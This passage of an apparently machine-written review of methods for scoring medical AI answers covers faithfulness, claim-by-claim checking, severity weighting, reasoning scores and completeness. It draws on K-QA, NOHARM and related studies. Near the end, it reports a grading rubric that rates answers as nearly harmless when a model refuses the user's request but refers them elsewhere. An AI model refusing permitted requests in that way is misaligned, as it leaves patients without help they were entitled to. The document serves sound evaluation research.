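| Clarity | make its main point clearly and stay focused | typically 88–97% | 0.26, 0.61 | 0.35 |

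A true statement can fail the faithfulness test. Suppose the question is about surveillance after a scabies outbreak and the passage gives the period as 12 weeks. An answer that gives the right period and adds that staff should wash bedding on a hot cycle is factually consistent because the part that draws on the passage is correct, but it is not faithful because the passage doesn't mention bedding. The extra advice may be sound, and may appear elsewhere in the same document. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge this and say the score means "faithful to the provided evidence", not to UK guidance as a whole. An answer can also be faithful but wrong, for example if it repeats a withdrawn passage word for word.

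The best model more likely scored 64% because the models drew on several of the up to 15 passages in the prompt, while the judge checked against only one, than because a third of its answers contained falsehoods. Consistent with this, faithfulness fell sharply when the search program ranked the right passage lower, while completeness and clarity fell only slightly. Extra advice is still worth measuring because it gives readers more to misunderstand, but the score needs a name that distinguishes it from accuracy.

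Factual consistency is the criterion closest to accuracy, but the judge's marks for it agreed with the experts' marks hardly more often than expected by chance. The experts didn't agree especially well with each other either. Kappa tends to be low when nearly every answer passes, which may be part of the reason. Feldman and colleagues base their conclusions on faithfulness and completeness, so the study doesn't establish how often the free-text answers were false.

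### Checking an answer claim by claim

A verdict on a whole page doesn't show which sentence was wrong. Claim-by-claim checking does. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, adapted the method to medical answers:

1. A language model rewrites each sentence as one or more short claims that make sense on their own.
2. A second model checks each claim against a source. This can be a trusted document, passages that a search program finds in medical literature, or simply what the checking model already knows.
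3. The score is the number of true claims divided by the total number of claims.

The second step needs more than two possible verdicts. *CLATTER* (2025) describes a general method for checking text against a document. The checker breaks a claim into parts and decides whether the document supports each part, contradicts it or does neither. The claim counts as supported only if every part is. But this rule treats a contradiction and a lack of evidence alike, so an evaluator who wants to know how much of an answer is false should keep the verdict for each part.

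Medical advice is hard to split into separate claims. One answer in Huang and colleagues' data told a patient that if the tests were rare or uncommon, the doctors might recommend a specialist. FActScore, an older splitting method, turned this into "The tests are rare", which the answer never said, and a recommendation to see a specialist, with the condition left out. Instructions such as "Take ibuprofen for your pain" need rewording as statements before anyone can look them up. Expressions of sympathy can't usefully be called true or false. A claim that appears twice is also counted twice.

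FActScore's developers designed it for biographies. When Huang and colleagues labelled its output for three medical answers, 14 of its 75 claims (18.7%) were usable for fact-checking. Their own method, MedScore, produced 39 claims, of which 28 (71.8%) were usable. A third method, VeriScore, did better on this measure, with nine usable claims out of ten, but it produced no claims to check for 14.7% of the answers in a larger set of 300.

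Three answers are a very small sample, but results from outside medicine also suggest that the subject matters. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that 409 of 410 claims, taken from biographies and answers about science and geography, correctly reflected the original text. In the closest comparison for MedScore, only one of 39 claims distorted the original. Most of MedScore's unusable claims could not be verified or had lost a condition.

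The choice of source and checker matters as well. Huang and colleagues applied three splitting methods and four ways of checking to the same 300 answers, which a language model had expanded from doctors' replies on Reddit. These are the average shares of claims that came out as true:

| Splitting method | GPT-4o's own knowledge | OpenBioLLM's own knowledge | The doctor's original reply | Medical literature |
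|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 32.0% | 84.3% | 80.9% | 45.3% |
| MedScore | 70.5% | 95.1% | 93.4% | 63.0% |
| VeriScore | 81.9% | 94.3% | 94.4% | 65.2% |

The same answers could be reported as 32% or 95% accurate, depending on how an evaluator scored them. OpenBioLLM, a model specialised in medicine, accepted most of the badly split claims, which inflated its scores. The literature search often failed to find a relevant passage, and the checker then marked true claims as false. Claim scores are therefore comparable only when the splitting method, source and checker are the same. They also cover only what an answer states, so an answer that omits a vital warning can still score 100%.

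The method's main advantage is that nobody has to predict the error. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one error at a time in answers to HealthBench questions and scored both versions against the physicians' criteria. The most common result was a tie. They counted each comparison as 1 if the original scored higher, 0.5 if the two tied and 0 if the damaged version scored higher. The average was 0.599, where 0.5 would mean that the criteria couldn't tell the versions apart.

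They then took 380 pairs with tied scores and checked the answers claim by claim against search results. The checker extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and marked it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors that the criteria had missed. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of these may have been mistakes, since nobody had verified the originals. For now, a flag is a reason for a clinician to check the claim, and counting flags as errors would probably make the answers look less accurate than they are.

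An alternative is to add criteria for known types of error. When Farrow and colleagues tried this, the grader detected 90.6% of fabricated evidence but only 61.8% of wrong treatments. It also often flagged real studies as fabricated if they were newer than its training data. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, instead adds a claim-by-claim check to HealthBench and publishes a weighted rate of false claims, because small factual errors are easy to miss in long, fluent answers.

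### Weighting errors by severity

Suppose a parent asks about paracetamol for a feverish child, and the answer contains 12 claims. Eleven are true, but the twelfth gives the dose as 150 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, ten times the correct 15. The answer scores 11/12, or 92%, even though a parent who followed it could poison the child.

A second answer gives the right dose but gets three trivial facts wrong, such as the year the drug first went on sale. It scores 9/12, or 75%, and ranks below the dangerous answer. Adding 12 more true claims to the dangerous answer would raise its score to 23/24, or 96%, without making it safer.

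The obvious remedy is to give important claims more weight. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety benchmark for advice on clinical consultations, weights mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1:8:24. If the dose in the paracetamol example is weighted 24 and every other claim 1, the dangerous answer scores 11/35, or 31%, and the one with the trivial mistakes scores 32/35, or 91%. The ranking is now sensible, but the scores depend heavily on the weights. If the dose were weighted 8, the dangerous answer would score 58%.

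The NOHARM team chose the ratio by trying many combinations and looking for stable rankings. This is useful for ranking models, but it gives no reason to think a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. The benchmark also applies the weights to recommended actions and combines wrong actions with missing ones in a single score, so it doesn't measure accuracy alone.

*OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) bases its weights on clinical risk instead. It tests whether models can spot bad treatment recommendations for cancer patients, and the largest part of its safety score, 30 points out of 100, depends on not approving unsupported therapies. A model that wrongly approved half of them would lose 15 points. Readers may disagree about whether that penalty is large enough, but the formula is published, so they can substitute their own weights.

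A scale can account for the severity of errors without any arithmetic. Under *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), an answer scores 1 out of 5 for accuracy if it contains even one false statement that could directly harm a patient, such as a wrong drug dose, and 2 if it contains significant errors that are not immediately dangerous. The paracetamol answer would score 1 however many true claims it also made. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), which uses questions about hospital discharge summaries, makes a similar distinction on a 0-to-2 scale between unsupported details that would mislead clinical judgement and those that would not.

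*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also objects to treating all errors as equally severe. Its score counts risky kinds of language, including doses, contraindications, urgent instructions and mentions of high-risk drugs. It doesn't check whether these are correct, so the right dose of paracetamol would raise the score just as a wrong one would. The score is therefore more useful for deciding which claims to check first than for scoring accuracy.

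All of these schemes require people to agree on which errors are severe. In Farrow and colleagues' study, pairs of clinical reviewers judged whether each planted error would change a diagnosis or treatment, and they agreed on 69.2% of 117 cases. Much of the disagreement concerned fabricated evidence, overconfidence, unsupported extra diagnoses and needless urgency. Without those four types of error, agreement rose to 84%. Reviewers agreed strongly about wrong doses and wrong thresholds, but HealthBench's criteria were especially poor at detecting both, and weighting dose errors heavily doesn't help if the grader misses them.

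The simplest way to avoid arguing over weights is to report serious errors separately, as the Med-PaLM raters did when they recorded the clinical significance of each fault. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 12 claims each, and the only errors are tenfold dose errors, one in each of ten answers. Then 99.2% of the claims (1,190 of 1,200) are true, but 10% of the answers are dangerous. A hospital deciding whether to let patients use the model needs to know the share of dangerous answers at least as much as the share of true claims.

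## Scoring clinical and epidemiological reasoning

Checking an answer claim by claim shows whether its statements are true, but not whether they support its conclusion. Reasoning needs a separate score because a model can reach the right answer through invalid steps or reason validly from a wrong fact.

Correct answers with bad support are easy to find. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 answered 159 of 203 questions from an orthopaedic training exam correctly (78.3%), above the fifth-year trainees' average of 73%. The researchers then checked the references in 44 correct and 44 incorrect answers. GPT-5 had invented or misrepresented a reference in 22 of the incorrect answers and 7 of the correct ones.

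Yan and colleagues include an example of the opposite case among the failures they published with GlobalHealthAtlas. One question asked which of four countries had the highest use of smokeless tobacco among boys aged 13 to 15. The team's own public-health model gave figures of 60% for Pakistan, 19% for Bahrain, 17% for Yemen and 8% for Qatar, and concluded that the answer was Pakistan. The conclusion follows from these figures, but the model had made them up. The reference answer puts Qatar first with 9.4% and Pakistan at 6.4%. The grader gave the model 3 out of 10 for reasoning, the level for large logical gaps, citing major factual errors in the chain of thought. In effect, the model lost marks for the same factual errors under both accuracy and reasoning.

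Scoring factual errors and invalid reasoning separately is useful because they need different fixes. Putting the right survey or guideline in the prompt may well correct a wrong fact, but a model that draws invalid conclusions can still draw them from the right guideline.

### Two kinds of reasoning and their typical errors

In clinical reasoning, a clinician uses one patient's findings to reach a diagnosis and then a plan. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the protocol for a scoring tool named REACT-AI, divides this process into steps: gathering and prioritising information, forming a picture of the problem, weighing the possible diagnoses, planning treatment under uncertainty and reflecting on one's own thinking.

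Epidemiological reasoning connects an exposure, such as a vaccine or a pollutant, to an outcome in a population. The usual error is to conclude that the exposure caused the outcome when something else produced the association. A grader who knows only clinical errors will probably miss epidemiological ones, so a rubric should name both kinds.

| Error | Field | Example of the invalid step |
|---|---|---|
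| Settling on a diagnosis too early | clinical | The answer blames chest pain on reflux and never accounts for the sweating and breathlessness. |
| Ignoring how rare a disease is | clinical | A screening test for a very rare disease is positive, so the patient almost certainly has it. |
| A plan that doesn't follow | clinical | The answer diagnoses a viral infection and recommends antibiotics for it. |
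| Circular argument | both | The drug works because patients who take it benefit from its effect. |
| Confounding (a third factor drives both) | epidemiological | Coffee drinkers get more lung cancer, so coffee causes it. In fact, more of them smoke. |
| Reverse causation | epidemiological | People who have just quit smoking die sooner than those who carry on, so quitting is dangerous. In fact, illness makes many people quit. |
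| From groups to individuals | epidemiological | Countries that eat more fat have more breast cancer, so a woman who eats more fat is at higher risk. |
| From a population to a subgroup | epidemiological | Smokeless tobacco is common in Pakistan, so boys of 13 to 15 there must use it most. |

The last example is how the model GLM-4.7 reached the same wrong answer to the tobacco question.

The following invented public-health answer has a true conclusion but an invalid argument. A user asks whether measles vaccination saves children's lives. The model answers that it does, because in a northern district 90% of children are vaccinated and 10 in every 100,000 die of measles each year, while in a southern district 50% are vaccinated and 40 in every 100,000 die. It concludes that the vaccine protects the children who receive it.

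The vaccine does protect children, so the conclusion deserves full marks for accuracy. But if the southern district is poorer, malnutrition and a shortage of hospitals could make measles four times as deadly there, and the figures would look the same even if the vaccine did nothing. District totals also don't show whether the children who died were unvaccinated. A valid argument would need a comparison of vaccinated children with similar unvaccinated ones, ideally from a randomized trial.

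A grader can reveal this kind of flaw by replacing the exposure with something that clearly doesn't affect the outcome. The northern district probably also has more dishwashers, so the same argument would show that dishwashers prevent measles deaths. An official who learns to accept the argument because its conclusion is true this time could be misled by it when the conclusion is false.

### Rating the whole chain of thought

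The easiest method is to read the model's chain of thought and give it a single score. On the GlobalHealthAtlas scale, 1 is for steps that make no sense, 2 for circular or dangerous inferences, 3 for large gaps, 5 for steps that are logical but superficial, and 7 for a clear causal chain that fits epidemiological principles. The measles answer should get about a 3.

Some of the levels are oddly specific. A 10 requires "deep understanding of surveillance mechanics", which, taken literally, would exclude a faultless argument about salt and blood pressure. A 6 is for a chain that describes what happened but doesn't explain why, which overlaps with the scale's separate dimension for insightfulness.

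A worse problem is that the grader sees the reference answer. Yan and colleagues published eight wrong answers with their scores, and all eight got 3 for reasoning. The team chose these cases as failures, so they aren't a fair sample, but their arguments differ greatly in quality. One question asked for the most cost-effective way to help people quit smoking. The reference answer was nicotine replacement, on the grounds that it raises quit rates by 7%, compared with 3% for brief advice from a doctor. The reference reasoning left out the cost of both. GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking chose the doctor's advice, on the grounds that it costs little and reaches many smokers. Whichever option is right, they considered cost, as an argument about cost-effectiveness must, but the grader marked both down for contradicting the reference reasoning.

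The way the team produced the reference chains makes this more likely. They gave a language model an answer and a draft chain, and told it to tidy the reasoning without changing the conclusion. If the answer is wrong or out of date, the reference chain still supports it.

### The zero for missing reasoning

GlobalHealthAtlas requires the grader to give 0 for reasoning to any answer without a chain of thought, "regardless of the final answer's correctness". The rule is easy to apply, and a grader can't assess steps that aren't there. But it scores a missing chain lower than one that makes no sense, which gets 1. Readers also can't tell from a low average alone whether a product argues badly or doesn't show its arguments.

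This matters for one of the paper's strangest results, GPT-5-mini's average of 3.63 out of 10, which was lower than that of several models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. OpenAI withholds the raw chains of thought of its reasoning models from users, so it is reasonable to suspect that a run of zeros lowered the average.

The overall score is the plain average of six dimensions, so each contributes a sixth. Replacing a perfect 10 with a 0 therefore removes 10/6, or 1.67 points, and that is the most the rule can cost directly. Suppose GPT-5-mini got 0 for reasoning on every question and deserved 10 every time. Its average would rise from 3.63 to 5.30, which still leaves it well behind the three leaders:

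| Model | Average | Lead over GPT-5-mini | Lead if GPT-5-mini had full marks for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 7.33 | 3.69 | 2.03 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6.93 | 3.30 | 1.63 |
| The team's public-health model | 6.62 | 2.99 | 1.32 |

With a more realistic reasoning score of 7, the average would be 4.80. The rule may have contributed to the low score, but it can't explain the whole gap with the leaders.

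A missing chain of thought could also lower scores on dimensions other than reasoning. The grader scores the response "including its Chain of Thought" on all six dimensions, and the published examples show that the models were told to answer single-choice questions with only a letter. Without a chain of thought, the grader must judge completeness, terminology and insight from that letter alone. A correct letter that scored 10 for accuracy, 0 for reasoning and 2 on each of the other four dimensions would average 3.00.

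GPT-5-mini averaged 4.95 on single-choice questions and 2.61 on written ones. Its overall average of 3.63 is possible only if about 44% of its graded answers were single-choice, compared with 50% or 51% for the three leading models, so the grader may not have scored GPT-5-mini on the full set of questions.

Scores for each dimension and a count of the missing reasoning chains would settle most of this, but Yan and colleagues report neither for the benchmark. An evaluator can avoid the problem by recording a missing chain as "not shown", leaving it out of the reasoning average and publishing the number of such answers alongside that average.

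### Comparing the chain with an expert's steps

A more exact method is to have experts write down the steps that a good answer needs, then count how many of those steps the model took. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, did this for 500 hard questions from ten public datasets. Their benchmark, MedThink-Bench, covers ten fields, including public health. Two physicians broke the reasoning for each question into short steps, and a third resolved their disagreements.

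Twelve models then answered the questions and wrote out their reasoning. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, received the question, the model's whole chain of thought and one expert step at a time, and decided whether the chain supported that step. The score for a question is

reasoning score = expert steps the chain supports ÷ all expert steps.

Medical experts also graded the chains by counting the steps they considered necessary and how many of those the model had taken. The correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the model. The judge ranked the twelve models in nearly the same order as the experts did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.88, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The judge graded everything in 52 minutes for about 80 cents, while the experts took almost 62 hours.

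Without the expert steps, the same judge had to determine which steps a question needed, and its correlation with the experts fell to between 0.01 and 0.27, and the tau to 0.06. It gave the twelve models averages between 0.82 and 0.91, far above the experts' averages of 0.45 to 0.76. A judge with no reference steps evidently scores a fluent chain of thought as sound. Scores also depend on the judge's size. Large judges gave Llama-3.3-70B's chains between 0.52 and 0.55, but three small ones gave the same chains between 0.70 and 0.89.

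However, the formula doesn't penalize false steps. If the experts list five steps and a chain supports four of them, the score is 4/5, or 0.80, even if the model adds three false steps. Zhou and colleagues describe the score as covering correctness and comprehensiveness, but it only measures how many of the experts' steps the chain supports. The experts' own grades work the same way, so the high agreement doesn't show that the judge can spot invalid steps. In one case, the judge gave credit for an idea that the model had considered and later rejected.

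The remedy is to also report the share of the model's own steps that are valid. In the example, that would be 4 out of 7, or 0.57. The Med-PaLM raters similarly recorded evidence of correct and incorrect reasoning separately.

MedGemma-27B, a fairly small medical model from Google, had the best reasoning score from the experts (0.759) but answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the best accuracy, 69.2%, but a lower reasoning score than MedGemma-27B. Zhou and colleagues suggest that wrong answers sometimes contained partly valid reasoning, and that some models reached right answers by flawed reasoning. Length may also be part of the explanation, since a long chain that mentions everything will cover more of the experts' steps. And o3's raw chain of thought is hidden, so the experts could grade only the explanation in its output. The ranking is therefore weak evidence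 that MedGemma-27B reasons better than o3.

Graders can also score clinical reasoning stage by stage. In 2025, Rao and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, gave 21 models 29 standard cases in instalments. Medical students scored the output at each stage against the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Technology Networks reports that every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the information, but that the models did consistently badly at earlier steps, such as listing the possible diagnoses. Scoring only the final diagnosis would have hidden this weakness, which matters to doctors who consult a model before test results are back because they rely on the steps it does worst.

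### Altered questions

A benchmark with "reasoning" in its name may score only the final answer. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) measured reasoning by which option a model chose. Their six leading models from late 2025 scored between 85.7% and 91.7%, with no significant difference between them. *Beyond Accuracy* argues that the chosen option can't show whether a model used the right evidence. Changing the question can partly reveal this, even if nobody reads the model's chain of thought.

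Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran the best-known test of this kind. They took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the changed questions and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions of those 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step. A model that works out the answer should reject the remaining original options, while one that looks for the most familiar match will probably choose one of them.

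| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The paper's table numbers its rows by the size of the drop, but its text numbers the models in a different order, so readers can easily assign GPT-4o's result to Claude. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* gives ChatGPT the drop of 18 questions, which matches the text.

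DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained specifically for reasoning, lost the least. The margins of error are wide because there were only 68 questions (the 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1 runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points), but drops of more than 30 points are too large to be noise.

The drops reflect more than pattern matching. Exam questions often require choosing the best of several imperfect options, and a model may have learned that "none" is usually a decoy. Doctors might also do worse on the altered questions, but Bedi and colleagues didn't test this. The comparison would have been useful. On mARC-QA, another test designed to require reasoning, five physicians averaged 66% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 52%, according to Prem and colleagues. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), which uses questions about medical images, controls for the effect of the new option by first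 adding "none" while keeping the right answer, then removing the right answer. If accuracy falls at the first stage, the wording of the new option is part of the problem.

Newer models do better but still have this weakness. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol in September 2026 on MetaMedQA, a version of MedQA with some unanswerable questions. It scored 94.6% where one of the ordinary options was right, and 73.9% on the 115 questions where "None of the above" was right. The two scores come from different questions, so the gap of about 21 points isn't directly comparable with the drops in the 2025 study. On another 162 questions, many about an organ that doesn't exist, the right response was to say that it didn't know or couldn't answer, and GPT-6 Sol did so for 8.6% of them.

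Nananukul and Kejriwal made a harsher alteration by removing the answer options entirely. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two medically specialised models lost the most. They also tested whether models had memorised the exams by showing them only the options and asking for the question. The strongest models could reconstruct about one question in four, but their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the scores. This doesn't prove sound reasoning, because a model can still use the options as hints on a question it has never seen.

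*MamaBench* (2026) instead tests whether a model changes its diagnosis when details of the case change. It consists of paired cases in maternal and child health, in which a medical team altered as little as possible to change the correct diagnosis. For example, a baby who turns yellow on the third day usually has harmless newborn jaundice, but one who turns yellow within hours of birth may have a serious blood disorder. The benchmark records "diagnostic fixation" when a model gets the first case right and then gives the same diagnosis for the second. Because the first answer has to be right, ignorance of the disease in the first case doesn't count as fixation.

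*ASCENT* (2026) tests whether a model can recover from a wrong premise instead of reasoning validly from it. In 75 step-by-step cases, the team replaced the latest working diagnosis with one that was too broad, too narrow or unrelated, or swapped the order of two working diagnoses. They then checked whether the model still produced at least one correct diagnosis. A similar public-health test would be easy to build. It could present a false figure early in an outbreak report, contradict it later, and check which figure the model bases its advice on.

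### Whether written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer

Every method that grades a chain of thought invites the assumption that the text records how the model arrived at its answer. Researchers call a chain "faithful" if it does. *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, a study of DeepSeek-R1, is optimistic on this point and treats the chain as a way to check whether the model reasons as medical experts do.

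The newer evidence is discouraging. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) tested 14 models on four medical benchmarks. When the researchers edited questions to destroy information the answer depended on, the models changed their answers in only a minority of cases. Corrupting the models' chains of thought did not change their accuracy, and asking for a chain of thought gave no better results than asking for the answer directly. The pattern held for large and small models, and for those specially trained in medicine or reasoning.

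Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's results point in the same direction. Switching off GPT-6 Sol's reasoning lowered its accuracy by 2.0 points on MetaMedQA and by 3.2 points on DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult published cases. The model evidently didn't need to write out its reasoning to answer most of these questions. When it does write a chain of reasoning, its answer could therefore have come from something other than that chain, though this doesn't prove that the chain is misleading.

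Nearly all of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, many of which have been public for years. A strong model may be able to answer such questions without step-by-step reasoning. A chain of thought probably contributes more to the answer when the problem is new and has several dependent steps, such as calculating a dose from weight and kidney function, or estimating how many vaccine doses would stop an outbreak. Evaluators who care about such problems should test models on them directly.

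*Position, Not Provenance* (2026) describes a good way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, applied to models that answer questions about medical images. A second model changes exactly one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as "left" to "right", and records the answer that the edited text implies. The first model passes if its answer changes to that one. Counting any change would be too lenient, because a model that answered at random could pass. The researchers also reword the reasoning without changing any facts, to see whether rewording alone changes the answer.

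A reasoning score is still useful if the chain is unfaithful, but it then measures the argument, not the process that produced the answer. The REACT-AI protocol says that its tool assesses the reasoning a model displays, not whether this matches the model's internal computation. The displayed argument can still affect readers. *Beyond Accuracy* points out that users may take an explanation as evidence that the model has made a valid inference, and a health official may repeat a bad causal argument in a report whether or not the model relied on it.

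A high score for the quality of an explanation can't predict that the model will get the next patient right. If the answer didn't depend on the argument, a sound argument is little reason to expect a sound answer in another case. An evaluator who needs that prediction should test the model on altered questions and report the result next to the explanation score, under a separate name such as "stability when the case changes".

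## Scoring completeness

An answer that omits a vital warning, such as a drug interaction, can still get full marks for accuracy and reasoning. The reader probably won't notice the omission, because it gives them nothing to doubt or look up.

Evaluators also disagree about what makes an answer complete. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes three definitions. Some evaluators require an answer to include whatever a reference answer contains. Others require it to address every part of the patient's question. DeLucia's team calls an answer incomplete if it omits something whose absence could lead the patient to an unsafe decision or delay necessary care. These definitions can conflict. If a woman asks which drugs she can buy for postpartum depression, an answer that doesn't mention suicidal thoughts could address her whole question but would probably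 be incomplete under the third definition.

### Turning coverage into a number

Whichever definition the evaluator adopts, the measurement has four steps:

1. List the key information points, which are the facts and recommendations in the reference answer that a complete answer should contain.
2. Mark each point as essential or optional before seeing any model's answers.
3. For each point, decide whether the answer contains it, in any wording.
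4. Divide the number of points covered by the number listed, once for all the points and once for the essential ones.

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is all right for back pain. An evaluator might list eight points and mark one model's answer like this:

| Key information point | Type | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding | essential | yes |
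| Don't take it unless the doctor managing the warfarin agrees | essential | yes |
| Black or bloody stools need urgent medical help | essential | no |
| Paracetamol is usually a safer painkiller | optional | yes |
| Naproxen carries a similar risk | optional | yes |
| Some cold remedies contain ibuprofen | optional | no |
| Heat can ease back pain | optional | yes |
| Staying active helps recovery | optional | yes |

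The answer covers six of the eight points (75%) and two of the three essential ones (67%). If it had left out the advice about heat instead of the warning about bleeding, it would still score 75% overall, but 100% on the essentials. Each of the three essential points changes the essentials score by 33 percentage points, so that score is informative only when averaged over many questions.

A completeness scale can also give priority to essential content. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* limits the score to 2 out of 5 if an answer omits even one critical component that changes the conclusion, however much else it covers. The GlobalHealthAtlas completeness scale does not distinguish critical omissions from others, and Yan and colleagues leave the grader to decide which information points are key.

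It is worth writing the list down, because LLM judges are bad at noticing omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed, added or altered one fact in clinical notes of consultations, then tested whether eight versions of an LLM judge scored the damaged note below the original. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, the judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of the team's two methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact ones.

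The checklist also has to be good. DeLucia and colleagues had models write checklists for questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, then score answers against them. The scores separated complete from incomplete answers no better than chance. When the model judges used general scales instead of a checklist, they did slightly better at best, and most of their false alarms were about gaps that clinicians considered non-essential.

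### K-QA and its successors

K Health, a company that runs an online clinic, developed an early method for separating essential from optional points. In *K-QA*, Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024) collected 1,212 questions that patients had asked the clinic's doctors. Physicians answered 201 of them, and a separate group of six split the answers into 1,589 statements, labelling 892 "must have" and 697 "nice to have". Writing the answers took about 400 hours and splitting and sorting them took about 50, so an evaluator who already has good reference answers can add key information points with fairly little extra work.

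The team gave each model two scores:

comprehensiveness = must-have statements the answer contains ÷ all must-have statements

hallucination rate = number of the physicians' statements, of either kind, that the answer contradicts

Hallucination rate and comprehensiveness are more informative together, because an empty answer contradicts nothing and so gets a perfect hallucination rate but zero comprehensiveness. GPT-4 did the grading, and its grades matched the majority of three physicians on 83.0% of a sample of 402 statements, about as often as the physicians agreed with one another.

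These are some of the results for the models of the time:

| Model | Must-have statements covered | Contradictions per 100 answers | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAlpaca (a small medical model) | 31.4% | 56.7 | 49 |
| GPT-4 | 57.5% | 23.9 | 63 |
| GPT-4 with three worked examples | 67.7% | 25.4 | 133 |
| GPT-3.5 with examples and medical search | 62.9% | 15.4 | 173 |
| Bard | 62.5% | 28.4 | 242 |

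No model covered more than 67.7% of what the physicians considered crucial, and the model with the best coverage did not have the fewest contradictions. However, the hallucination rate, like HealthBench's criteria, misses errors on points that the physicians never mentioned, so it does not fully measure accuracy.

Later benchmarks also check for essential points, but in different ways. *LLMEval-Med* (2025) divides its checklists into core and secondary requirements. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) lists six to eight critical actions for each of 60 scenarios, and a grader marks each one as a hit, partial or miss. It also has separate scales for harm from omissions and harm from bad advice.

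In one scenario, a patient can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks and has only ten days' supply of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. Claude Opus warned against stopping abruptly and suggested ways to get a bridging prescription, but none of its five answers gave a schedule for reducing the dose. When the question came from a psychiatrist, with some other details changed, all five answers included one. The model evidently had the information, so a test of its knowledge would not have predicted the omission.

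Gringras also found that a rubric can cause any grader who follows it to miss omissions. The main LLM judge scored omission harm as zero in 86.6% of the 551 answers in which a more detailed evaluation had found such harm. Two physicians who used the judge's rubric on 100 answers agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. The rubric therefore seems to be at fault, because it rates an answer as nearly harmless if it refers the user to help they can get, even when it refuses their request.

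In the detailed evaluation, the grader labelled 329 answers as addressing every critical action, but it also marked at least one action as a miss in 98 of them. It is safer to calculate the overall verdict from the individual marks than to have the grader produce it.

Weighted criteria can show whether models miss the points that matter most. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, describe a study by Ismail and colleagues in which leading models scored 80% to 90% on simple, low-stakes criteria but met only 32.4% to 41.7% of the critical ones. The study, *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), used five tasks and included only tasks on which the models' average score was below 60%. This rule favours tasks where models miss heavily weighted criteria, so the gap is probably smaller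 on ordinary questions.

### Omissions in real specialist consultations

The strongest argument for scoring completeness separately comes from *First, do NOHARM*. The first version, from December 2025, used 100 real cases in which primary-care doctors had written to specialists at Stanford for advice. The team collected 17,278 possible recommendations, good and bad, from eight models and merged them into 4,249 distinct actions, about 42 per case. Three physicians rated how much harm would result from taking each action if it was wrong, or omitting it if it was right. An error counted as severe only if all three rated it severe.

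The team then tested 31 models. The best made at least one severe error in about 9% of cases and the worst in 22%. A dummy model that only ever offered reassurance made one in about 29%, which shows that an answer can be unsafe even if nothing in it is wrong.

Omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, made up 76.6% of the severe errors. The abstract gives this figure as a share of all errors, but omissions made up 50.2% of harmful errors of all severities. Some of the imbalance comes from the cases. When the team simulated a model that picked actions at random, 63.9% of its severe errors were omissions, so the lists evidently offered more chances to omit something vital than to recommend something disastrous. The 76.6% figure is therefore weaker evidence that language models are especially prone to omissions. Omissions are still worth measuring, because an evaluator who checked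 only the models' recommendations would have missed about three quarters of the severe errors.

The team defined completeness as the share of cases in which a model recommended every action whose omission would cause at least moderate harm. Scores ranged from 28.2% to 67.1%. They did not correlate significantly with scores on any of the five outside benchmarks the team examined, including MedQA.

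The 2026 version of NOHARM adds ten altered forms of each case, for 1,100 tasks in all. Models risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors, and the share was larger in weaker models. The automatic grader sometimes counts an action as missing when the answer only implies it, which would inflate the omission figure somewhat. The team also warns that these rates apply to its selected cases and don't predict how often patients would be harmed.

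### Writing the criteria

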